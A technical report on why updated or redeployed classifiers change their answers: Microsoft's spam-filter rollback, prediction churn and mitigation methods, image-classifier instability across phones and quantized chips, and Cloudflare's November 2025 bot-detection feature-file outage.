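Restoring a classifier stops new errors, but the earlier ones still have to be corrected. In February 2026 Microsoft put the affected addresses on an allow list within a day, yet users then reported more quarantined mail, and a problem unblocking some addresses delayed the release of messages. On 12 February the company had confirmed that the filter was quarantining no new messages, but it was still releasing those already held.

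### What the revert leaves unsettled

A fixed model gives the same answer to the same input. If the filter had judged each message by its content alone, a change in spammers' mail could not by itself have made it start blocking ordinary Gmail messages. Either the model or its inputs for legitimate mail must have changed. Those inputs can change even when people write the same messages, because many spam filters consider how much recent spam came from the same sender or contained the same link. Microsoft has not published which inputs its model uses.

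The four-way comparison would separate the possible causes. The old mail is a sample of legitimate Gmail messages from early April, and the new mail is a sample from the days of the fault. The invented figures below show the share of each sample that each model would block.

| What set off the fault | Previous model, old mail | Previous model, new mail | Withdrawn model, old mail | Withdrawn model, new mail |
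|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update alone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| A change in the mail alone | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Both together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

The revert's success is evidence against the middle row, under which the previous model would have kept blocking the mail. It does not rule that row out, because a spam campaign could have ended at about the same time. To check, Microsoft would have to run the previous model on stored mail from 25 April, with the sender records as they stood that day. The other two rows differ only in how the withdrawn model handles old mail, which nobody outside Microsoft can measure.

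Knowing when Microsoft released the withdrawn model would also help. If Microsoft released it weeks earlier and it worked well until 25 April, something in the mail must have changed. If Microsoft released it that day, the update is the likelier cause. The change to the machine-learning logic that ended the Adobe fault on 24 April may have caused the Gmail fault soon afterwards, but no published notice links the two. The Gmail fault's start time is also uncertain. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notices, puts it at midnight UTC on 26 April, more than 14 hours after the time given in press reports.

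The two causes may also be linked. If spammers began sending mail that looked like ordinary Gmail messages and Microsoft retrained the model on it, the comparison would point to the update alone, even though data drift had prompted it. To test this, Microsoft could train the same model again without the newest spam and see whether the fault disappears. The public can't check this because Microsoft shows its detailed notices only to signed-in administrators, as emailexpert's *Microsoft Exchange Online Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing, According to Multiple Reports* points out.

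### Why an update can break what used to work

A retrained model can be better on average and still fail on cases that its predecessor handled well. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) illustrates this with two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. They disagree on only 1% of cases if the newer one is right wherever the older one was, but on 19% if they make entirely different mistakes.

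Prediction churn counts every changed answer, whether the change is good or bad. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the harmful changes "negative flips", which are cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two more measures and credits Bansal and colleagues with introducing the term "backward compatibility" for this problem. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made.

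Take a test set of 10,000 messages on which the old filter makes 500 errors. The new filter corrects 250 of these and makes 150 new ones:

- Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.
- Churn is (250 + 150) / 10,000 = 4%.
- The negative flip rate is 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%.
- Backward trust compatibility is 9,350 / 9,500 = 98.4%.
- Backward error compatibility is 250 / 400 = 62.5%.

None of these figures shows which messages the new errors affect. If the test set contains 300 legitimate Gmail messages and all 150 new errors are among them, the filter now blocks half of those messages even though its overall accuracy has improved. An operator who wants to catch a fault like the one in April 2025 has to compute the negative flip rate separately for each large group of senders.

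Churn can occur even when a model is retrained on the same data with the same architecture, the case studied in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021). Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs settle on slightly different boundaries between the classes. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) separates this randomness from real differences between the old and new models, such as their architecture or the data used for early training. Averaging over several new models reduces only the flips caused by randomness, and adding more models soon stops helping.

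Small updates can have large side effects. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, found that negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The highest rates exceeded 60%, but the count included summarisation tasks, where any drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. Spam filters should therefore not be expected to do as badly.

Engineers have worked on limiting churn since at least 2016, when Milani Fard and colleagues described in *Launch and Iterate* how they trained each new classifier to stay close to its predecessor. One way to do this is distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the old model's predictions. If a message is labeled spam, the old model gave it a 70% probability of being spam, and the two count equally, the training target is 85%. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues,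 2021) proved that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn.

Another method is to average the old and new models once both are trained. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, take a weighted average of each parameter in the two models. This reduced negative flips after retraining on new data while keeping the gain in accuracy, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original. Adam (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, keeps both models and combines their predictions, so no single model has to be both stable and adaptable, but both have to be run.

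*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes preserving the margins between old classes when an update adds new ones. This reduces negative flips, but on its own it can leave the model undertrained on the new classes. To find the predictions most likely to change, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training one extra model on a random resample of the training data and ranking predictions by how much the two models disagree. On eight chemistry datasets, the top tenth of this ranking contained between 48% and 83% of the predictions that retraining later changed. The ranking identified these predictions better than a single model's uncertainty did. A mail provider could use the same method to choose which messages to have people label before a release.

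Keeping a new model's predictions close to the old model's is less attractive in spam filtering than in most applications, because the operator retrains precisely to change how some messages are classified. If the old model misses a new kind of phishing, distillation trains the new model to miss it too. If the old model produces false positives, as Gmail's did, the new model may produce them too.

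### Drift that spammers cause on purpose

Most data drift is not deliberate, but spammers change their mail because the filter blocks it. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a campaign in November 2026 whose emails posed as news of a Microsoft service failure. Real notices of such failures also arrive by email, including Microsoft's own alert about the February fault. The more closely phishing resembles these notices, the harder it is for a filter to block the phishing and still deliver the real ones.

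This kind of drift can change the correct decision even when legitimate mail stays the same. If 1,000 legitimate messages and ten spam messages a day contain a certain kind of link, a filter that can't tell them apart should deliver them all. If spammers start sending 4,000 such messages a day, the legitimate messages look the same as before, but four out of five messages with the link are now spam. This is concept drift, and a model that learns it correctly will block the 1,000 legitimate messages. Microsoft's explanation that the messages resembled spam fits this pattern. The lasting remedy is to add an input that separates the two groups, such as whether the recipient has written to the sender before.

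Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter through poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the resulting model makes errors they want. Attackers might try to get spam labeled "legitimate" into the data so that the filter learns to deliver it. They can also fill spam with the features of ordinary mail, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail and users stop trusting it. This second attack would produce the same symptoms as the Gmail fault, but so would spammers who were only trying to make their mail look harmless, and Microsoft has not reported any poisoning.

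An operator can limit the damage by checking where training labels come from, testing every new version on a reference set of legitimate mail that outsiders can't add to, and giving the new model a small share of live traffic first (a canary release). Robustness needs testing as well as accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies some messages correctly but can be fooled by small deliberate changes to them that would not have fooled the old model.

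Monitoring the incoming mail does not always reveal deliberate drift. Most drift detectors compare the data in two time windows, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) works out which changes such a comparison must miss. The paper uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution over time, which is data drift in general. A detector that compares the last seven days with the seven days before misses a pattern that repeats every seven days. If a spammer sends a certain kind of mail only on Mondays, the traffic changes sharply from Monday to Tuesday, but every seven-day window contains the same share of that mail. The start of the campaign would still show up, so the operator has about two weeks to notice it before the windows match again.

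Hinder and colleagues confirmed this on simulated streams of 1,000 data points. With a repeating pattern, a detector with two sliding windows typically returned p-values between 0.27 and 0.39, which give no reason to suspect drift. A detector that compared the latest window with all earlier data returned p-values of practically zero. Running detectors with different windows side by side therefore catches many changes that a single detector would miss. Tests that examine one feature at a time miss changes in how features combine. For example, Gmail senders and document links could each be as common as before but appear together far more often.

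A simpler way to spot a possible rise in false positives is to track the filter's own decisions. If the share of Gmail messages sent to quarantine jumps from one day to the next, the operator can see that something has changed without labeling any messages. The jump does not show whether the model or the mail changed, but it does show which messages to examine first.

### What a rollback gives up

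The model that Microsoft withdrew on 1 May had presumably been trained on more recent attacks than its predecessor, so the rollback removed the fault but also lost what the newer model had learned from those attacks. Suppose that each day the newer model blocks 30,000 legitimate messages that the older one would deliver, and stops 2,000 phishing messages that the older one would miss. Rollback is then better only if a delivered phishing message does less than 15 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate one. It may do more, because an administrator can release a message from quarantine, whereas a stolen password can expose a whole organisation. Microsoft has not published the actual number of messages in either category.

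Three days after the revert, Microsoft announced another fault, in which Exchange Online sent possible phishing messages to the Junk folder, where users can open them, instead of quarantine. The older model could have caused this by rating recent phishing as less dangerous, but so could an unrelated mail-routing error. Microsoft marked the fault as fixed a day later without giving a cause, according to Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (4 degradations at 2025-05-06 08:03)* (2025).

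Narrower responses keep more of the new model's improvements. The rules that administrators could write during the Gmail fault left the new model filtering all other mail, but a rule that admits everything from Gmail also admits spam sent from Gmail accounts. Allowing individual web addresses, as Microsoft did in February 2026, is safer, though the process was slow and had its own errors. A third option, adapted from Adam's method, uses both models, but only for the affected senders. The filter would block a Gmail message only if both versions classified it as spam, and would use the new version alone for all other senders. This would remove most of the false positives and confine the loss of protection to Gmail, but it would require running two models on that mail.

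A restored spam filter also gets worse over time because spammers keep changing their mail, so its operator eventually has to retrain it. The legitimate messages that the withdrawn model blocked are then the most useful examples. Some can go into the training data and the rest into the reference set that every later version has to pass.

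## One image classifier on many phones

When a spam filter starts blocking ordinary mail, either the model or the mail may have changed. With an image classifier, researchers can keep the model fixed, change only the device it runs on and count how many predictions change. This measures the effect of redeployment alone, without retraining.

### The same model on five phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran this experiment with MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, without adjusting its parameters. They mounted five phones, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S10, in front of a computer screen in a curtained room. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed each picture from five angles, taking 68,125 photographs in all.

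Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but on 14% to 17% of the pictures, the model was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share "instability". They leave out pictures that the model got wrong with every phone, because it is hard to say which wrong answer is worse. Prediction churn would also count a change from one wrong answer to another.

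An operator who compared accuracy would have seen only the gap of about five points between the best and worst phones. The other errors fell on different pictures for different phones and cancelled out in the totals. Some instability occurs even on a single phone. A Galaxy S10 that nobody touched took two photographs a second apart, and the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Still, labels differed much less often between photographs from one phone than between photographs from different phones.

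The researchers then varied one thing at a time:

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Image processing (two desktop programs) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | not reported | 0.6% |

A phone's image signal processor turns the sensor's raw signal into a picture by correcting colours and removing noise. The researchers could not access all of this processing on any of the phones, so they used ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop instead. The 14.1% therefore shows how much such processing can matter, but it does not measure how much the processing differed between these five phones. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up, and no row isolates the effect of the lens or the sensor.

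For the last row, the researchers loaded the same stored files onto another five phones. A Huawei and a Xiaomi gave matching answers, which differed slightly from the other phones' answers. To find out why, the researchers compared hashes of the decoded pictures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one byte almost certainly changes it. The hashes differed, so the phones were decoding the JPEG files differently. With PNG files, all five phones gave the same answers.

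These phones are now old, and photographing a screen differs from photographing a bottle. Newer measurements are narrower but agree with these results. In *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how cloudy water is from Samsung photographs taken in a closed box with fixed lighting. They then ran it without retraining on Huawei photographs of 103 of the same samples. Below 10 units, the error was about the same as on the Samsung photographs, but above that the model increasingly underestimated cloudiness. The lighting was the same for both phones, but the Samsung's exposure was set manually and the Huawei's automatically. An operator who only checks whether water exceeds 5 units might not notice the drift, but one who needs to distinguish 20 units from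 40 would.

*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reports accuracy for 13 classes of waste that researchers photographed with two phones. In 11 classes, each model's accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between phones. For mango peel and potato peel it differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points. The paper attributes these larger gaps to difficult objects, because the hardest ones were all photographed with one phone, the Galaxy M31. But if the phone and the object change together, the data can't rule out an effect of the phone. Cidon and colleagues avoided this problem by photographing the same pictures with every phone.

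### Faults in the code around the model

Before a photograph reaches the model, the app decodes the file, puts the colour channels in order, shrinks the picture and converts the colour values to a range such as −1 to 1. App developers often have to rewrite these steps without seeing the training code, and a mistake produces no error message. For example, if a model trained on values from −1 to 1 receives values from 0 to 1, the effect is the same as washing out the picture, but the model still recognises some objects.

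*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for finding such mistakes. The developer adds a few lines to the app to log the model's inputs and outputs. The tool runs the same data on a workstation through a reference pipeline, a version of all the steps known to be correct. If accuracy is lower on the phone, the tool compares the two logs layer by layer, dividing each difference by the layer's range of values so that the differences are on the same scale. A difference at the model's input suggests a fault in the preparation steps, and a sudden jump at a later layer suggests a fault in the operation there. The developer can also write checks for particular faults, such as one that swaps the red and blue channels back and tests whether the logs then match.

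Qiu and colleagues introduced one fault at a time into image classifiers on Android phones:

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Colour values in the wrong range | up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Qiu and colleagues also used the tool to find two faults in the TensorFlow software that runs compressed models. The faults reduced some versions of MobileNet to 0% accuracy, and the team reported them to TensorFlow's developers in 2021. Accuracy is still sensitive to how images are prepared. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) found that a different way of resizing and cropping reduced accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the loss from compressing the model.

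Under the definitions used here, these faults are data corruption, because the app records an unchanged scene wrongly. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) argues instead that the input pipeline should count as part of the model's environment. Both views lead to the practice recommended in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026), which is to give the model, preparation constants, compression settings and decision thresholds a single version number. An operator who rolls back then restores all of them together, instead of running a previous model with the new resizing code.

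### Why a compressed copy is a different model

Phones and small chips often run a copy of the model with 8-bit whole numbers in place of the original 32-bit numbers. This is quantization, and it cuts the memory for the parameters to about a quarter. In the simplest method, which Qiu and colleagues describe, the software takes the smallest and largest values in a group and divides the range between them into 255 equal steps:

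stored = round((value − min) / (max − min) × 255)

restored = stored / 255 × (max − min) + min

Suppose a tiny classifier adds up three features of a picture, weighted by 0.299, 0.299 and −0.600, and labels the picture "backpack" if the sum is positive and "purse" if it is negative. If every feature equals 1, the sum is −0.002 and the label is "purse". Quantizing the weights with a range from −1 to 1 stores 0.299 as 166 and −0.600 as 51, which convert back to 0.302 and −0.600. The sum becomes +0.004 and the label changes to "backpack". A change this small would not alter the label of a picture whose sum was 0.5.

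The software also quantizes the values that pass between layers, and it sets their range by running some sample pictures through the model. One unusual picture can stretch the range from −1 to 1 into −1 to 9, which makes every step five times as coarse. Shin compared two tools that compressed roughly the same part of an object detector. The detector's score fell by 37% with the tool that took its range from the largest value seen, but did not fall with the tool that smoothed the range over the sample pictures. Shin attributes the gap mainly to how the tools set the range.

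Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, compared 32-bit and 8-bit copies of two standard classifiers on 500 photographs. The labels differed on 8.0% of the photographs for one classifier and 6.8% for the other. For a smaller network they differed on 2.7%, mostly where the original was unsure. Its average confidence was 0.42 on the pictures whose labels changed, compared with 0.83 over all pictures. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when individual labels change. According to *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025), nearly all compressed variants of the ResNet18 network stayed close to 69% accuracy.

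Compression is model drift because it changes the labels a model assigns, even though nobody retrained the models. Cai and colleagues add that a compressed copy can match the original on the training data and still do worse on new data.

A migration can therefore cause model drift and data drift at once, when the new device has a different camera and needs a smaller copy of the model. Running both copies on photographs from both devices separates the effects, as in the four-way comparison. The two drifts may also make each other worse. Cidon and colleagues found that pictures with unstable answers mostly had low confidence, and the small network's labels changed mostly on low-confidence pictures too. If a new camera makes more pictures borderline, compression may change more labels.

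### The same compressed file on different chips

Even an identical file can produce different labels on two chips. Shin ran one 8-bit file of ResNet-50, another standard classifier, on several devices. The 32-bit version gave the same label on all 1,000 pictures for every pair of devices tested. The 8-bit version did so only when both devices used the same routine for whole-number arithmetic. With different routines, the labels agreed on 958 to 965 pictures, while accuracy stayed about the same. The routines add up the products exactly but round differently when they scale the total back to 8 bits.

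*MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, found much the same. A very simple test network gave different outputs on most combinations of device and software, although the developers had expected 8-bit arithmetic to remove differences between Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices.

By contrast, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that their 8-bit models gave byte-for-byte identical outputs on 500 photographs across two Raspberry Pi boards, which are small computers with ARM processors. This held even though timing suggested that the boards used different multiplication instructions. Both boards ran the same version of the same software library, which probably matters more than the make of chip, since two ARM boards in Shin's study disagreed on 35 of 1,000 pictures. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also explain why some Intel-type processors differ. An older instruction adds pairs of products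 in 16 bits, which can't hold more than 32,767, so a sum such as 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 is cut to 32,767. Different versions of the routine pair the numbers differently, so their results can differ.

In the worst failure in Shin's tests, a Qualcomm chip ran a ResNet-50 file that another tool had quantized, but ignored the settings stored in the file and reported no error. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The same file worked on an ordinary processor, and accuracy on the Qualcomm chip recovered to 73.5% when Shin quantized the model with Qualcomm's own software. The same kind of file failed to build for a chip from another maker, DEEPX, which is safer because the model can't be deployed.

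### Finding the cause after a migration

An engineer can separate these causes without any new labels by checking in this order:

1. Compute the hash of the model file on the old and the new device, and of the files with the preparation constants and thresholds. If the hashes differ, the devices are not running the same classifier. Where the new device needs a compressed copy, compare its hash with the one recorded when that copy passed its tests.
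2. Put the same stored photographs on both devices and run them. Use the original camera files, so that decoding and resizing are part of the test.
3. Compare the processed inputs, meaning the arrays of numbers that enter the model. If they differ, the fault is in the preparation steps, and the engineer can compare them one by one.
4. If the processed inputs match, compare the outputs. A difference now comes from the model file or the software and chip that run it, and a layer-by-layer comparison shows where it begins.

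If everything matches and the live service still does worse, the camera or the scene has changed. Replaying stored files skips the camera, where much of the instability in the first experiment arose, so the engineer then has to photograph the same objects with both devices.

Revealing a 1% change in a hosted classifier takes 300 inputs, but 75 stored pictures are enough to reveal a 4% disagreement rate like the one in Shin's tests. Estimating the rate takes more pictures. The engineer should also score both devices on the same pictures, because a subset can be easier than the full set. Accuracy on Shin's 1,000-picture subset was almost ten points higher than on the full set of 50,000.

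Comparisons of outputs need to allow for some difference in scores. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra switched only the software backend on one board, the 32-bit scores changed on all 1,000 pictures, but the labels stayed the same. This is harmless for an app that shows only the top label, but it may matter where a threshold on the score triggers an action. The researchers also found that software can, without warning, run something other than what the engineer requested, so the log should record which backend ran.

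Replay is now common beyond phones. *Scalpel* (2025) describes a tool that feeds the same camera images and laser scans to the software used in the cloud and in self-driving cars, and flags differences between the outputs.

The first check is easy to automate. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs software agents on a main computer and on nodes such as a Raspberry Pi, and moves them between machines. The main computer stores each model version under its SHA-256 hash. When an agent moves, the main computer pins the version the agent uses. The node fetches any files it lacks, checks each against its hash and starts the agent only when all are present. The source keeps its copy until the destination confirms that the agent has started. If a model doesn't arrive, the system restarts the agent where it was.

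The hash check protects against a missing, damaged or wrong file. But an agent can pass this check and still resize pictures wrongly or run on a chip that ignores the quantization settings. Kasnesis and colleagues report no systematic measurements. Their demonstration moved an agent that counts detections, while the image detector stayed on the laptop. For model changes, the system also offers a shadow run, in which a second version processes the same live inputs but nobody acts on its answers.

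### Choosing the response

| Result of the checks | Kind of change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model file | Model drift | Install the right file |
| Different processed inputs | Data corruption | Repair the preparation steps |
| Same inputs, too many changed labels | Model drift | Choose another compressed version |
| Everything matches, live photographs do worse | Data drift | Fine-tune for the device |
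| No version runs well enough on the device | Any of these | Send the work to the cloud |

Repairing the preparation steps should come before any training, because the repair needs no labels and a model retrained first would learn the fault, as it would with any data corruption.

The compressed version should come from the chip maker's own tool where there is one, and a 32-bit copy is worth testing too, because compression does not always make a model faster. In Shin's tests, the 8-bit ResNet-50 ran up to 2.1 times faster than the 32-bit one on processors with suitable instructions, and up to 1.76 times slower on others. Shin also tried to make two chips agree by restricting the scaling factors to powers of two, which had worked on a single graphics chip, but agreement fell from 958 to as low as 869 pictures in 1,000. Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, simulate quantization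 during training so that one model tolerates the differences between vendors' tools and needs no retraining for each chip.

Fine-tuning for the device helped when the cameras differed. Cidon and colleagues continued training on Samsung photographs and added a penalty whenever the model's internal description of a Samsung photograph differed from that of a matching iPhone photograph. Instability between the two phones was 7.22% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.91% with the penalty, a cut of 46%. The abstract reports a 75% cut, which may be relative to the model before any fine-tuning. Using only ten iPhone photographs per class gave 4.22%, nearly as good as the full set. Using none, and instead randomly changing the colour, contrast and compression of the Samsung photographs, gave 4.52%. Accuracy also rose slightly. Processing raw images from both phones in the same way reduced instability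 by only 11.5%, and only two of the five phones could supply raw images. Cameras whose scenes keep changing are a larger problem because they need repeated retraining.

Sending pictures to the cloud lets the operator run the original 32-bit model in one place, but it takes more time and bandwidth. In a system that looks for machine faults in sensor readings, Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026), in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, measured 23.1 milliseconds for a cloud round trip and 0.09 milliseconds for a local answer. Working locally also cut the data sent per 200 readings from 63.6 to 7.2 kilobytes. Their "edge" computer was a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, so a real factory would probably see longer round trips. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Edge Intelligence*, add privacy as a drawback, since the data leave the device.

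An operator could send only the pictures with low confidence scores. In the small network that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested, compression changed labels only on pictures where the original's confidence was below 0.5. That threshold applies to the 32-bit scores, so an operator whose devices run only the 8-bit copy would need to find a new one for the 8-bit scores.

Running the classifier in the cloud doesn't remove differences between phone cameras, and compressing photos for upload can add another difference. In Cidon and colleagues' tests, photos averaged 3.05 megabytes at the highest JPEG quality and 0.25 megabytes at quality 50. Varying the quality barely changed accuracy but made the answers to 7.6% of the pictures unstable.

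## Cloudflare's bot detector in November 2025: restoring an input file

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which relays and protects the traffic of many websites, ended a much larger failure than Microsoft's by restoring an earlier version of a file that its bot-detection model uses as input. Cloudflare kept the same model, whereas Microsoft had repaired its spam filter by going back to an earlier one.

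The model is part of Bot Management, a product that scores each request to a website from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* classifies scores of 1 to 29 as automated or likely automated. Website owners write rules based on the score, for example to block every request that scores below 30.

The score depends on features, which are traits of a request such as its headers or browser signals. The model gets its list of features from a feature file. Because bots change tactics quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network.

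### A query that returned too many columns

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), Cloudflare's chief executive, traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The database stores its data in tables under "r0", which users normally reach through matching tables under "default". Before the change, a user who requested a table's columns saw only those under "default". Afterward, the results also included those under "r0". The program that builds the feature file did not specify a database when it requested the columns, so it received duplicates and wrote them into the file as extra features.

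The model used about 60 features, and the bad file contained more than 200. Prince also says the file doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the file normally listed more features than the model used, or the query returned more than two copies of some columns.

### Errors on one proxy, zeros on the other

Every request passes through a proxy, a program that applies the website owner's settings before sending the request on. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the oversized file broke each in a different way. The new proxy sets aside memory for at most 200 features. When the file exceeded that limit, the proxy crashed because it did not handle the resulting error, and visitors got a server error page.

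The old proxy kept running but could not calculate scores properly, so it gave all traffic a score of 0. According to its documentation, Cloudflare reserves 0, which is outside the scoring scale, for requests that Bot Management did not evaluate. Because 0 is less than 30, a rule that blocked every score below 30 now blocked people as well as bots. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let all traffic through, including bots. Customers on the old proxy who did not use the score noticed nothing.

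Website owners could have switched off such a rule, but most could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Some owners took their sites off Cloudflare. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, dates the first moves to about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X moved at about 13:40. Its site became reachable again, but it no longer had Cloudflare's bot filtering, and the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

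The outage also made a second classifier, the spam detector in Cloudflare's email security service, less accurate because the service temporarily lost a source of information on the reputation of internet addresses. Prince reports no critical effect on customers.

### Why finding the cause took two hours

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
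| 11:32 | Engineers begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and test an earlier one |
| 14:30 | The good file is in place across the network |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

These times come from Prince's timeline, though his opening paragraph puts the first failures at 11:20. Finding the cause took 129 of the 182 minutes between the first errors and the good file. Most of the remaining delay until 17:06 came from restarting services and a backlog of login attempts.

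The symptoms came and went because Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Each new file replaced the last one everywhere, so the network failed, recovered five minutes later and failed again, until the whole cluster was updated and every file was bad. In ThousandEyes' external monitoring, a test of the same service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

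Engineers suspected an attack because internal faults rarely repair themselves and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks. Its status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. Engineers also spent time limiting traffic to Workers KV, a data store that depends on the proxy, because it was the first service to show trouble. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, adds that the company's own security systems kept staff from using some of the tools they needed.

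The five-minute rhythm was a clue because it matched the schedule of the feature file. If each machine had logged a hash of the file it loaded, engineers could have sorted the failed requests by file and found that errors occurred only with some files. The same check finds a wrong model file after a move between devices.

### Corrupted data that can look like drift

Cloudflare later described the cause as an automatic update to its bot classifier. In this report's terms, this was data corruption followed by a software failure, not drift. The list of inputs was wrong, and the new proxy crashed when it read the list. The visitors had not changed, and neither had the relation between a request's traits and the chance that it came from a bot.

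On the old proxy, an operator who saw only the scores would have seen a normal mixture suddenly give way to a single impossible value that made every visitor look like a bot. The sudden start and the impossible value both point to a fault, rather than to a flood of automated traffic, which would be label shift, or a model that no longer recognised people. A smaller fault might not have shown these signs. A file with 120 entries, half of them duplicates, would have stayed under the limit of 200, and the model might have returned scores that were wrong but plausible.

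Rolling back the model would not have helped, because an earlier version would have read the same bad file. Retraining could have done lasting damage. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and one feature has a weight of 2. If the file lists that feature twice, training can give each copy a weight of 1, because the sum is the same. Common training methods tend to produce this split because they penalise the squares of the weights, and 1² + 1² = 2 is less than 2² = 4. When an engineer repairs the query, the second copy disappears and the feature counts for only half as much as it should. The retrained model then starts making errors on correct inputs.

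*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle at Meta. If sound stops working in a new version of the Facebook app, the audio features used by the model that ranks posts go wrong, and the model may get worse. If Meta retrains the model on data from those days, it gets worse again when engineers fix the sound. Testing the retrained model may not reveal the problem, because the held-out examples come from the same days and probably have the same fault. Fixing such a bug often takes Meta's engineers longer than the time between training runs.

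Restoring the earlier file avoided all this but left the detector with a slightly outdated list of features. Sadeghian and colleagues treat corruption as a formal trigger for rollback.

### Checks on a file before it spreads

Several checks could have caught the fault:

| Check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Expected columns | The same column names more than once |
| Number of features | More than 200 instead of about 60 |
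| Range of the scores | Scores of 0 on a scale from 1 to 99 |
| Distribution of the scores | All traffic on the old proxy in the "bot" range |
| Staged distribution | Errors only on machines with the new file |

The first two checks need only the file itself and take almost no time, so they can run on every new version. Cloudflare already had a limit of 200 features, but it was meant to control memory use, and exceeding it crashed the program. A useful check rejects the file, keeps the previous one and alerts an engineer. Its limit should also be well below 200 when the normal number of features is 60.

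Cloudflare gives legitimate zeros to some internal and redirected requests, so the range check should raise an alarm when the share of zeros jumps, not at the first zero.

Monitoring the distribution of scores works best when changes are released in stages. Means describes in *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* how Cloudflare compared scores with known human and bot traffic, separately for each browser or type of network. In an earlier incident, false positives rose on home internet connections while engineers were releasing new software to one group of data centres after another. The errors spread in the same order as the release, so the engineers knew which change to reverse and did so before it had reached most of the data centres. The feature file of November 2025 went to the whole network at once, so there was no release order to compare with the spread of errors.

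Checks on the values of features are harder because they can raise so many false alarms. Engineers at Meta used to get an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. There were so many false alerts that they silenced them. Shankar and colleagues compare each day with the seven days before it:

z = (today's value − average of the last seven days) / standard deviation of those seven days

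If a feature is normally 95% complete, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a fall to 80% is 20 standard deviations below normal and clearly a fault. But a model at Meta can have 20,000 features. If their daily values followed a normal distribution, about 54 would be more than three standard deviations from their averages each day by chance.

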